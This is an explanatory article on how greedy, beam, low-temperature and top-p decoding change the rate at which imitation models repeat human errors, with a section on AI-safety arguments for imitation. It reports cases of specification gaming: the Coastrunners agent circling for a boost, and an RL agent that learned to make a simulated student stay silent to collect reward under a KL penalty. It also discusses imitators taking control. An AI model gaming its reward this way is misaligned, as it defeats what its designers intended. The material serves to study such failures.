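# How greedy, beam and low-temperature decoding change the error rates of models that imitate people

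## What an imitation model learns and how its output is chosen

An imitation model is a machine-learning system trained on records of human behaviour to predict what people would write or do next. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, start out as imitation models of written text. In robotics, the same approach is called behaviour cloning. For example, a program can learn from recordings of a human driver to predict the driver's next movement of the wheel. Two theoretical papers, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), treat the training task of language models as a special case of behaviour cloning.

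An imitation model produces a list of probabilities, one for each thing a person might do next. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks one output using that list, and engineers can change this rule without retraining the model. Depending on the rule, even a model that perfectly estimates how often people make some mistake can make it more often than they do, less often, or never. The idea that an imitator errs only as often as the people it imitates can therefore be wrong because of what the model learned or because of how its output is chosen.

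### Tokens, contexts and probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but words in other languages split into more pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. The full set of tokens, called the vocabulary, usually contains between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them.

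For each token in its vocabulary, the model assigns a conditional probability, which is the probability that the token comes next given the text so far, called the context. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

An imitation model's estimate of how often people get something wrong is conditional on the context. The estimate for a context that looks like a schoolchild's homework differs from the estimate for one that looks like a textbook, because different people write in those places and they make different mistakes. For an imitation model, "the human rate" therefore means the rate among the people who tend to write in contexts like the present one.

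Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of every longer text, through the product rule:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the textbook example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and, once "all" is in the context, gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the probability that the phrase continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, far too many for anyone to list a probability for each. With the rule, a hundred successive lists of next-token probabilities are enough to work out the probability of any one of these texts.

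### Why the best prediction is the human frequency

Suppose a manager e-mails 100 employees to ask whether their reports are ready. None of the reports are ready, and seventy employees reply "almost" while thirty reply "no". If a model has to predict the first word of the reply, what probabilities will training push it towards?

Training scores each prediction with a penalty that depends on the probability the model gave to the word the person actually wrote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability: zero for a probability of 1, and larger without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The average penalty over all the data is the cross-entropy, also known as log-loss, and training adjusts the model to make it as small as possible. For the 100 employees, using natural logarithms, the averages come out like this:

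| Probability the model gives to "almost" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The total penalty is lowest when the model gives "almost" a probability of 0.7, the share of people who wrote it. Moving a little probability from "no" to "almost" lowers the penalty on seventy replies and raises it on the other thirty, and the increase on each of those thirty is larger when "no" has less probability left. The two effects cancel only when the probabilities match the shares of people who gave each reply. A model that gave "almost" a probability of 1 would receive an infinite penalty the first time a person wrote "no".

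Statisticians call a scoring method strictly proper when only the true probabilities get the best expected score, and the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) lists log-loss among the standard examples. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) applies this to text, where the token-by-token loss reaches its minimum only when the model's next-token probabilities equal those of the data in every context. Other strictly proper scores would have the same effect. According to Aboulalaâ, log-loss differs from them because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, which lets the penalty for a whole text be written as a sum over its tokens.

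An imitation model carries information about minority choices because it is trained with cross-entropy. If training had only counted correct guesses, the best policy would have been to predict "almost" every time and be right seventy times out of a hundred, and training would not have rewarded the model for learning about the other thirty cases.

In a real training corpus, most long contexts occur only once, with a single continuation, whereas the e-mail example had a hundred replies to the same context. The model gets its frequencies by pooling across similar contexts, which produce similar internal representations, so what it learns from one carries over to the others. The 0.7 is therefore an estimate, and it may be a poor one if the pooled contexts differ in a way that matters. Aboulalaâ notes that the true distribution of human text generally lies outside the family of distributions that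 a given network can represent, so even ideal training yields only the closest available approximation. The training objective rewards matching the frequencies, but how closely a given model matches them has to be measured.

The training objective also has no term for truth or for what the writers would have wanted to write. If most people in some context repeat a false belief, a model achieves the lowest loss by predicting that belief most of the time. A high probability therefore indicates only that a continuation is typical.

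All of this describes a base model, which has learned only to predict human text. A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards. This training shifts probability towards preferred responses, so the model's probabilities may no longer match how often people give each response.

### From probabilities to one output

The employee example also illustrates the second stage. Suppose a perfect model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "almost" and 0.3 to "no", and answers the manager's e-mail a hundred times.

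The simplest decoding rule is sampling at T = 1. The computer draws the next token at random according to the learned probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats. T is the temperature, a number that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) explains that T = 1 leaves them unchanged. With this rule, about seventy of the hundred answers will begin with "almost" and about thirty with "no".

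Low-temperature decoding uses a temperature T below 1. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, which favours the more likely options. At T = 0.5, the 70 to 30 split becomes roughly 84 to 16, so the model still answers "no", but about half as often as the employees do.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, and samples from them in proportion to their probabilities. With p at 0.9, both answers remain, because "almost" alone reaches only 0.7, and the split stays at 70 to 30. With p at 0.7 or below, "no" is excluded. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed the rule to exclude the long tail of very improbable tokens, where model probabilities are least reliable. Aboulalaâ notes that if implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability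 at each step, a text of 500 tokens sampled at T = 1 is practically certain to contain at least one.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so all hundred answers begin with "almost". Low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero.

Beam search looks further ahead than greedy search by keeping a small number of partial texts. At each step, it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary and keeps the most probable results, until it can return the most probable complete text it has found. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes greedy search as the special case of keeping only one partial text.

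Beam search and greedy decoding both return "almost" when the answer is one word, but their outputs can differ when it has two. Suppose that people who start with "almost" continue in four equally common ways ("there", "done", "finished", "ready"), while nine in ten of those who start with "no" continue with "sorry". By the product rule, each "almost" answer has a probability of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, and "no, sorry" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Greedy decoding picks "almost" at the first step, so it cannot return "no, sorry". Beam search with two partial texts keeps and extends both openings, and returns "no, sorry" every time because it is the most probable complete answer, even though only a minority of people start with "no".

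### Sampling and search

In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) separate algorithms that sample from a distribution from those that search for the output with the highest score. Sampling draws an output at random according to the model's probabilities, as one might draw a member of a population. Search uses the probabilities to rank outputs and looks for the most probable one, which statisticians call the mode. Greedy decoding and beam search are both approximate searches for the mode. As the two-word answer shows, choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text.

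Sampling at T = 1 draws each token from the model's conditional distribution. By the product rule, the result is an exact draw from the model's distribution over complete texts, even though each step chooses only the next token. Among the common decoding rules, only sampling at T = 1 has this property in general.

The difference between search and sampling is clearer over a longer text. Suppose a text has ten points at which people split 70 to 30, and assume for simplicity that the choices are independent. The most probable sequence takes the majority option all ten times, with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.028. Search returns this sequence on every run, although fewer than three people in a hundred would write it. A typical person takes the minority option about three times, and so does a typical sample.

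Greedy and beam search also give the same output whenever the same model processes the same input, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as useful for formal documents, where variation could cause confusion. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) considers the most probable sequence a sensible target in translation or question answering, where the input tightly constrains the output, but suggests that more creative tasks may benefit from randomness. Neither consideration concerns how well the output reproduces human frequencies. By that standard, Aboulalaâ's verdict is that a continuation that is right in 45 per cent of contexts of some kind should appear 45 per cent of the time, so a rule that always produces it over-represents it.

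During training the context is always real human text, but during generation it increasingly consists of tokens that the decoding rule picked earlier. Each pick therefore helps determine which of the model's conditional probabilities are used next. An odd early choice can lead to contexts that people rarely create, where the model's estimates are worse. The standard example in behaviour cloning is a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* suggests that the drift seen in practice may come from imperfect learning rather than a basic limit of next-token prediction. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* finds that when no model in the available family fits the data exactly, better algorithms can reduce the compounding of errors, but only up to a point if they are to stay efficient.

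### What the choice of rule does to human mistakes

People often act against their own values. Suppose all hundred employees care about honesty, and the seventy who wrote "almost" knew it was false and would disown the reply if pressed. By their own standards, the employees' error rate was 70 per cent, and a perfect imitation model has learned that rate.

Sampling at T = 1 then produces the lie 70% of the time, which is the human rate. Sampling at T = 0.5 produces it about 84% of the time, and greedy decoding always produces it. Beam search never produces it if the two-word endings are as described above. If instead only thirty employees lie and seventy tell the truth, greedy decoding never produces the lie, with no change in the model's accuracy or in anyone's values.

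Greedy decoding can turn a small learning error into a large change in output. Suppose people choose the first of two options 52% of the time, but the model has learned 48%. Sampling at T = 1 chooses the first option four percentage points too rarely, which few users would notice. Greedy decoding never chooses it, though it always would if the model had learned the correct probabilities.

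## The claim that an imitator errs only as often as people do

The case for imitation as a safe way to build AI starts from the problems with optimisation. An optimiser looks for the action that scores highest on some measure, which is usually only a rough stand-in for what its designers want. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. In an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper* (2015), an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market does not take into account whether it causes a crash. *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists cases that have already happened in simulations. A program learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximised its score by circling to hit a single boost instead of finishing the race, and simulated creatures evolved for speed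 grew large legs and fell over.

Suppose one plan in ten thousand exploits a flaw in the measure and outscores every plan that doesn't. A person who chooses plans for ordinary reasons picks it about once in ten thousand tries. An optimiser that can find it picks it every time, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find it. A model that imitates this person is trained to predict accurately, not to score highly on the measure, so it picks the plan about as often as the person did. The model repeats people's mistakes only as often as people make them, because nothing selects for those mistakes.

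Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), described the appeal of this idea in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. He considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He says its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he describes a training game in which an AI tries to pass for a person doing a task. Only the person is trying to get the task done, so only the person's decisions are optimised for real-world results.

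Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the narrower conclusion that an imitator probably won't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and training pushes it towards being a good one. This argument doesn't require equal error rates, and could hold even for a model that made every ordinary human mistake twice as often as people do.

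### Three premises and one line of algebra

For ordinary mistakes, the claim needs three premises:

1. The model has the right conditional probabilities. In every context, it gives each action the probability with which people take it.
2. The decoding rule draws outputs from those probabilities unchanged.
3. In use, the model meets the same contexts as the people did, and equally often.

Let d(x) be the frequency of context x, p(a | x) the probability that people take action a there, and q(a | x) the probability that the copy does. Let e(x, a) be 1 if the action is a mistake and 0 if it is not. Then:

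copy's error rate = Σₓ d(x) Σₐ q(a | x) e(x, a) = Σₓ d(x) Σₐ p(a | x) e(x, a) = people's error rate

The middle step replaces q with p, which is valid when the model has learned p and the decoding rule does not change it. Both sides use the same d because the contexts match.

The argument holds for any definition of a mistake. If e(x, a) measures the size of a harm, the average harm is equal too. Theorists of imitation learning rely on the same fact. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) define the value of a way of acting as the average total reward over the sequences of events it produces. The learner never sees the reward, but two agents that produce the same sequences equally often have the same value whatever the reward is.

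"People's error rate" is an average, which can hide large differences between people. If nine people in ten get something wrong 2 per cent of the time and the tenth gets it wrong 52 per cent of the time, the average is 7 per cent, and a perfect imitator errs more often than most of the people it learned from. Even if the error rates are equal, a model that answers a million times as many questions as a person will make about a million times as many mistakes.

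### What follows if the copy does not sample

Carey does not discuss decoding rules, but he proves a result that bears on the premise about decoding. He splits an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left out. Nobody knows the implicit reward, but the demonstrations give some information about it, because the demonstrators do not do too badly by it on average. The reasoning, given in the post *when to use quantilization*, is that teachers may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves.

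Under that assumption, an agent that takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrators do keeps a guaranteed level of performance. Carey shows that no other distribution over actions has any guarantee if the implicit reward can be arbitrarily large, whether positive or negative. Any other distribution must take at least one action more often than the demonstrators and another less often. A large enough hidden penalty on the first action and a matching reward on the second can then make the agent's performance arbitrarily bad, while the two cancel out for the demonstrators.

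This applies to greedy decoding in the e-mail example, where employees write "almost" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Suppose each "almost" does 30 units of hidden harm and each "no" brings 70 units of hidden benefit. The employees average zero, since 0.7 × 30 equals 0.3 × 70. A greedy copy always writes "almost", so it does 30 units of harm every time. If both numbers were a thousand times larger, the employees would still average zero, but the copy would do 30,000 units of harm every time.

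This worst case is rather artificial, because it needs hidden benefits as large as the hidden harms. If the implicit reward can only subtract, the damage is limited. Carey's paper is mainly about quantilization, Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent that ranks the demonstrators' actions by explicit reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. Such an agent takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrators, so its expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times theirs. The same reasoning caps the harm from greedy decoding. A greedy copy writes "almost" 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as often as the employees do, so it can cause at most about 1.4 times their hidden harm. The cap rises quickly with output length. For the earlier text with ten 70 to 30 choices, search could multiply the harm by up to 1/0.7¹⁰, or about 35.

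Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In all three, an agent that optimised the explicit reward scored well on that reward but badly on true performance, as the argument from Goodhart's law predicts. Plain imitation did somewhat better than quantilization on the car and pinball tasks. In the hopping task, the imitator predicted a distribution over movements for each joint and used the average instead of sampling, so it did not meet the premise about decoding.

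### Doubts about the model and its contexts

Christiano's *Against mimicry* concludes that imitation has a serious flaw. A machine may be unable to match a person exactly, and the closest available match can be much worse than the person. Suppose a human stacks some blocks in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a human does. By many natural standards, the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time, because the human never stacks them slowly. The error rate rises from 5 per cent to 100 per cent even though the robot isn't searching for a high score. As Arbital puts it, "we don't actually have any guarantee at all" that the agent will do only what the user would.

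One standard Christiano names is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) also uses it in its argument. The divergence of A from B is the average, over the things A does, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under A to their probability under B. It is not symmetrical. Training on log-loss makes the divergence of people from the model small, so the model gives a decent probability to whatever people do, but it may still do things that people would not.

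Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. This mistake raises the model's average log-loss by only about 0.001 nats, so training does little to correct it. Sampling from the model produces the action about once in a thousand times. An optimiser allowed a KL divergence of up to 7 nats from the model can take the action every time, because doing so requires a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

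The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward. Developers of language models often add a penalty for straying far from an imitation model, hoping to keep the system's behaviour human. Cohen and colleagues tested this by having the base model Mixtral-8x7B play a student while a trained agent played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and its total divergence from the base model was limited to 10 or 20 per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. A divergence of 10 corresponds to a behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers go silent even that often.

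They add that such behaviours are "fairly unlikely to appear when sampling directly from the imitator". Their result therefore supports the original claim's contrast between sampling, which keeps odd behaviours rare, and optimising for a reward, which can find them. Greedy decoding and beam search also optimise, but for the model's own probability. At a single step, greedy decoding cannot pick a one-in-a-thousand action over a common one, and it makes common behaviour, including common mistakes, more common.

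The premise about contexts can fail because of the copy's own mistakes. Rajaraman and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which a task has H steps, the copy departs from the expert with probability ε at each step, and every step after the first departure also goes wrong. The expected number of bad steps then grows roughly with εH². With 100 steps and a 0.1 per cent chance of departure at each, about five steps go wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if the copy could recover at once. If a learner takes each action as often as the demonstrators did in the same situation, its expected shortfall from the expert falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But they prove that, without further knowledge of how the environment works, no learner can avoid the H² growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert what to do.

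Contexts can also change for reasons unrelated to the copy. A commenter on the post *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that humans, and hence imitations of them, are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. In the algebra above, d(x) would shift towards situations in which people do badly. The copy would then make more mistakes than its demonstrators made on their ordinary work, even if every conditional probability were correct.

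### A guarantee for a cautious imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a rigorous but weaker version of the claim. Its imitator acts in a world that never resets, so it cannot try again after a mistake. As it acts, it learns from a human demonstrator, whom it can ask to take over for a step.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the action well gain weight. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns, and it takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually sum to less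 than one, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose the imitator has two top models left of the employee who answers the manager's e-mail. One gives "almost" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the other gives "almost" 0.6 and "no" 0.4. The imitator writes "almost" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.3, and asks the employee the remaining 10 per cent of the time. When both models assign the same probabilities, it stops asking and samples from that distribution.

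The results depend on realizability, the assumption that the true demonstrator is one of the candidate models. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. Under this assumption, the true demonstrator stays among the top models for the imitator's whole lifetime with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the demonstrator's prior weight. Theorem 1 shows that the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, over infinite time, is finite, so the imitator may never stop querying the demonstrator but will do so less and less often.

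If the true demonstrator is among the top models, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action is at most the true probability. The imitator is therefore no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action on its own. Including the steps where the demonstrator takes over, the total probability of an action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, where θ is the current probability that the imitator queries the demonstrator. This factor approaches one as θ approaches zero.

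Theorem 5 turns these step-by-step limits into a limit on bad events. Let P be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true demonstrator still among the top models, is at most:

t²s / [ log(t²s / 27P) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s)^⅓ / 3P^⅓) ]³

Here s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. The bound approaches zero as P does, so an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. The theorem also requires that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action.

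The bound shrinks very slowly as P falls, because it depends on the logarithm of P (a polylogarithmic dependence). If P is already tiny and falls from one in N to one in N², the logarithm doubles and the bound becomes only about eight times smaller. The theorem therefore does not show that a one-in-a-million accident remains anywhere near one in a million. The limit on queries holds only on average, so a rare bad event might coincide with an unusually long period of querying, when the factors of 1 + θ accumulate. A separate theorem shows that the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's in the long run.

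Cohen and colleagues argue that the most important thing is to keep very unlikely events unlikely. People tolerate fairly bad outcomes at 1 or 2 per cent but keep devastating ones much rarer, so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is less worrying than a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent. This is a sensible priority for a guarantee against disaster, but it does little to help someone estimate how often an imitator will repeat an ordinary lie or arithmetic slip.

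The guarantee also depends on sampling. If the demonstrator takes an action two thirds of the time and a greedy copy always takes it, the copy takes it 1.5 times as often. More learning cannot reduce that factor, because it remains even when the copy has learned the demonstrator's probabilities exactly.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their imitator with a travel agency that has three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator decides whether it should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an Instagrammable look. Each client wants each of these four features in one third, two thirds or all of the recommendations, and the demonstrator intuits these rates correctly. Three clients and four features give twelve rates, each with three possible values, so there are 531,441 candidate models of the demonstrator.

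After each recommendation, a client compares how probable all the recommendations so far would be under the correct rates and under every other permitted set of rates. The client quits if any other set makes them more than 100 times as probable as the correct rates do.

In twenty simulated runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator needed an average of about 487 queries and no client ever quit. Clients need a recommendation on three eighths of the steps, so it handled roughly 96 per cent of about 12,000 recommendations by itself. This is far better than Theorem 5 can promise. With the paper's setting of α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, the bound exceeds 1, and so rules out nothing, unless the demonstrator's own probability of the bad event is below about e to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹. (The paper does not do this calculation, which follows from its formula.)

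Now suppose a greedy copy that has learned every rate perfectly replaces the imitator. One client wants vegetarian options two thirds of the time and the other three features every time. The copy includes all four features in every recommendation. The vegetarian options have a probability of 1 under the rival hypothesis "always" and 2/3 under the correct rate, so each recommendation multiplies the likelihood ratio against the correct rate by 1.5. By this report's calculation, which is not in the paper, the ratio is 1.5¹¹, or about 86, after eleven recommendations and 1.5¹², or about 130, after the twelfth, when the client leaves.

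A copy that samples would include the vegetarian options twelve times in a row with probability (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent, as would the demonstrator. The first time either leaves them out, that omission rules out "always" for good. Greedy decoding raises the chance of losing the client this way from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent. If the client has two features, each with a rate of two thirds, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.5² with each recommendation, and the client leaves at the sixth.

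None of these twelve recommendations is a mistake on its own, since the client is often happy with vegetarian options. The copy fails because the client wanted variety. If the client had wanted vegetarian options every time, and the demonstrator had forgotten them in a third of her recommendations, a greedy copy that always included them would have corrected her mistakes.

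## How temperature, greedy choice and beam search change how often a behaviour appears

At the travel agency, an imitation model that had learned every rate perfectly still lost the client because it always chose the most common option. When a model has learned the human rates perfectly, only the decoding rule can make its error rate differ from the human one, and we can calculate the difference. Suppose 60% of programmers leave out a check for malicious input when they write code that accepts input from strangers. How often will a perfect imitation model leave it out at each decoding setting?

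### Temperature multiplies the log-odds

If the model gives option i a probability of pᵢ, sampling at temperature T gives it

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options and makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every option, so it cancels when one option's probability is divided by another's:

pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T) = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^(1/T)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

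log[pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T)] = (1/T) × log(pᵢ / pⱼ)

The log-odds between two options are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and temperature multiplies them by 1/T. The log-odds double at T = 0.5 and grow fivefold at T = 0.2. This holds for every pair of options, regardless of the other options. Two equally likely options have log-odds of zero, so they stay equally likely at any temperature above zero. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) also defines temperature sampling as scaling the log probabilities by 1/T.

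Software divides the model's raw scores by T before turning them into probabilities, which has the same effect. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2% at T = 1, and about 87%, 9%, 4% and 0.1% at T = 0.5. Halving T makes the top token 10 times as probable as the second most probable one, up from 3.2 times, because the ratio is squared.

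The programmers can either leave the check out or put it in. The table shows what happens to a 60% habit and a 30% habit.

| Temperature | Habit that 60% of people have | Habit that 30% of people have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1.4% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

A 60% habit can grow by at most two thirds, because it cannot exceed 100%, but a minority habit can shrink by any factor. If 5% of programmers make some slip and the rest all do the same correct thing, the slip appears about 0.3% of the time at T = 0.5 and about once in 2.5 million times at T = 0.2. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces rare mistakes by a much larger factor than it increases common ones, at least when there are only two options.

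Aboulalaâ describes the Gumbel-max trick, an equivalent way to sample that shows why low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding. The computer divides each token's score by T, adds a random number from a fixed distribution (the standard Gumbel), and picks the token with the highest total. Multiplying all the totals by T does not change which is highest, so the computer could instead leave the scores unchanged and multiply the random numbers by T. Temperature therefore sets the size of the noise. The 60% option starts with a lead of log 1.5, or about 0.41. The noise overturns this lead 40% of the time at T = 1, about 12% of the time at T = 0.2, and never at T = 0.

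### More than two options

When people have more than two options, a habit can be the most common one even if only a minority have it. Suppose 30% of programmers use an unsafe function and the other 70% split evenly among seven safe ones, so the unsafe function is three times as common as any single alternative. A model that reproduces these rates at T = 1 will use the unsafe function 56% of the time at T = 0.5, 97% at T = 0.2 and 100% under greedy decoding. If there were only one safe alternative, the same 30% habit would disappear under greedy decoding.

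When the temperature is lowered slightly from T = 1, an option becomes more likely if its probability is above e^(−H) and less likely if it is below. Here H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is the average of −log p over the options, weighted by p. For the eight functions, e^(−H) is about 14%, so the unsafe one becomes more likely and each of the others becomes less likely. For a plain 70 to 30 split, e^(−H) is about 54%, so the 30% option becomes less likely.

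As temperature falls, the probability of the second most likely option can rise before it drops. Suppose one option has a probability of 30%, another 28%, and six more have 7% each. The 28% option rises to 40% at T = 0.5, because both leaders take probability from the other six. It reaches 41% at T = 0.2, then drops to 33% at T = 0.1 and to zero under greedy decoding. A test at a moderate temperature could therefore show an error becoming more common, even though greedy decoding would never produce it.

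Top-p sampling, by contrast, doesn't change the relative odds of the options it keeps at each step. In the example with eight functions, p = 0.9 keeps the unsafe function and six of the safe ones, so the unsafe function's share rises from 30% to 33%. According to Aboulalaâ, systems conventionally apply temperature first and top-p second, and the order matters. If a behaviour has a 30% probability and there is only one alternative, it appears 30% of the time with p = 0.8 alone and 16% of the time with T = 0.5 alone. With both settings it never appears, because the lower temperature raises the alternative's probability to 84%, which exceeds the 80% cut-off, and top-p then removes the less likely option.

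### The overall rate under greedy decoding

These figures are for one context at a time. To get an overall error rate, we need to average over contexts, using the frequency d(x) of each context x. Under sampling at T = 1, each context contributes its human error rate. Under greedy decoding, a context contributes its full weight if the error is the most likely option there, and nothing otherwise:

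greedy error rate = Σₓ d(x) × [1 if the error is the most likely option in x, 0 if not]

The overall rate is therefore the share of contexts in which the error is the most likely option.

Suppose programmers leave out the input check 20% of the time on average. They might leave it out 20% of the time in every kind of program, or 60% of the time in quick scripts, which make up a third of all programs, and never in other programs.

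| Decoding rule | 20% in every context | 60% in a third of contexts, never elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 6% | 23% |
| Sampling at T = 0.2 | 0.1% | 29% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 33% |

If we know only that people make an error 20% of the time, we can't tell whether greedy decoding will make it more or less common. That depends on whether people make the error occasionally in all situations or mainly in situations where most of them get it wrong.

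How much greedy decoding can raise the average error rate depends on the number of options. With two options, greedy decoding picks the error only in contexts where people make it at least half the time. The share of such contexts is at most twice the average human error rate, so an average of 20% can rise to at most 40%. With ten options the limit is higher, because an error can be the most likely option with a probability just above 10%. An average of 20% could then rise to 100%.

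The result also depends on which contexts the model can tell apart. Suppose a weak model cannot distinguish quick scripts from other programs. It gives leaving out the check a probability of 20% everywhere, so greedy decoding never leaves it out. A better model recognises the scripts, which are a third of all programs, and correctly raises the probability to 60% there. Greedy decoding then leaves out the check in every script, so the better model has an error rate of 33% even though its predictions are more accurate. Both models would have an error rate of 20% if they sampled at T = 1.

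Better predictions can also help. Suppose people always leave out the check in 60% of programs and never in the rest. Under greedy decoding, a model that can't tell the two kinds of program apart leaves it out every time, while one that can leaves it out only in the 60% where people do.

### Identical copies make identical mistakes

Greedy decoding gives the same output for the same input, so if one copy of the model leaves the check out of a script, every other copy does too, and so does the same copy when asked again. Under sampling at T = 1, two copies that write the same script both leave it out only 36% of the time, and when one leaves it out, there is a 40% chance that the other includes it. At T = 0.2, both leave it out 78% of the time, so most of the benefit of a second attempt is lost.

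With greedy decoding, copies of a model make the same mistakes when given the same request. This matters when someone relies on copies to check each other's work, or when one flaw in many programs is worse than different flaws in a few. An attacker who finds that one greedily decoded program is missing a check knows that every program written from the same request is missing it too. But the developer can find the flaw just as easily, because a single test shows what every copy will do in that context.

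Sampling does not automatically make copies of a model independent. Computers usually draw the next token with a pseudo-random number generator, which *The Token Not Taken* places at the final step of selection. If two copies start their generators from the same seed and process the same input in the same way, they will make the same choices, including the same mistakes.

### Sharpening tokens or whole outputs

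So far, each behaviour has been a single option, but decoding rules work on tokens, and people can express one behaviour in several ways. Suppose employees are asked whether a report is ready when it is far from finished. 30% falsely answer "almost", 25% falsely answer "nearly", and 45% truthfully answer "no". Most employees lie, but "no" is the most common answer, so greedy decoding always produces the truthful one. At T = 0.5, the share of lies falls from 55% to 43%.

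Later choices of wording have a different effect, which depends on whether the decoding rule sharpens each token or the whole output. For example, of people who are late for a meeting, six in ten might start their message with "Sorry" (option A) and then give one of ten equally common true reasons. The other four might write only "Traffic" (option B), which is a false excuse. Each complete honest message then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the excuse has a probability of 0.4.

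As with "no, sorry" earlier, greedy decoding and beam search give different results. Greedy decoding never produces a lie, while beam search that keeps two partial texts always does. Sampling can produce the same reversal.

At T = 0.5, ordinary sampling squares the probabilities of the two opening words and rescales them. "Sorry" then has a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Suppose we square the probabilities of the complete messages instead. The excuse has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, and the ten honest messages have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036. The excuse then has a probability of 0.16 / 0.196, or 82%.

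| Decoding rule | Honest message (A) | False excuse (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5, token by token | 69% | 31% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
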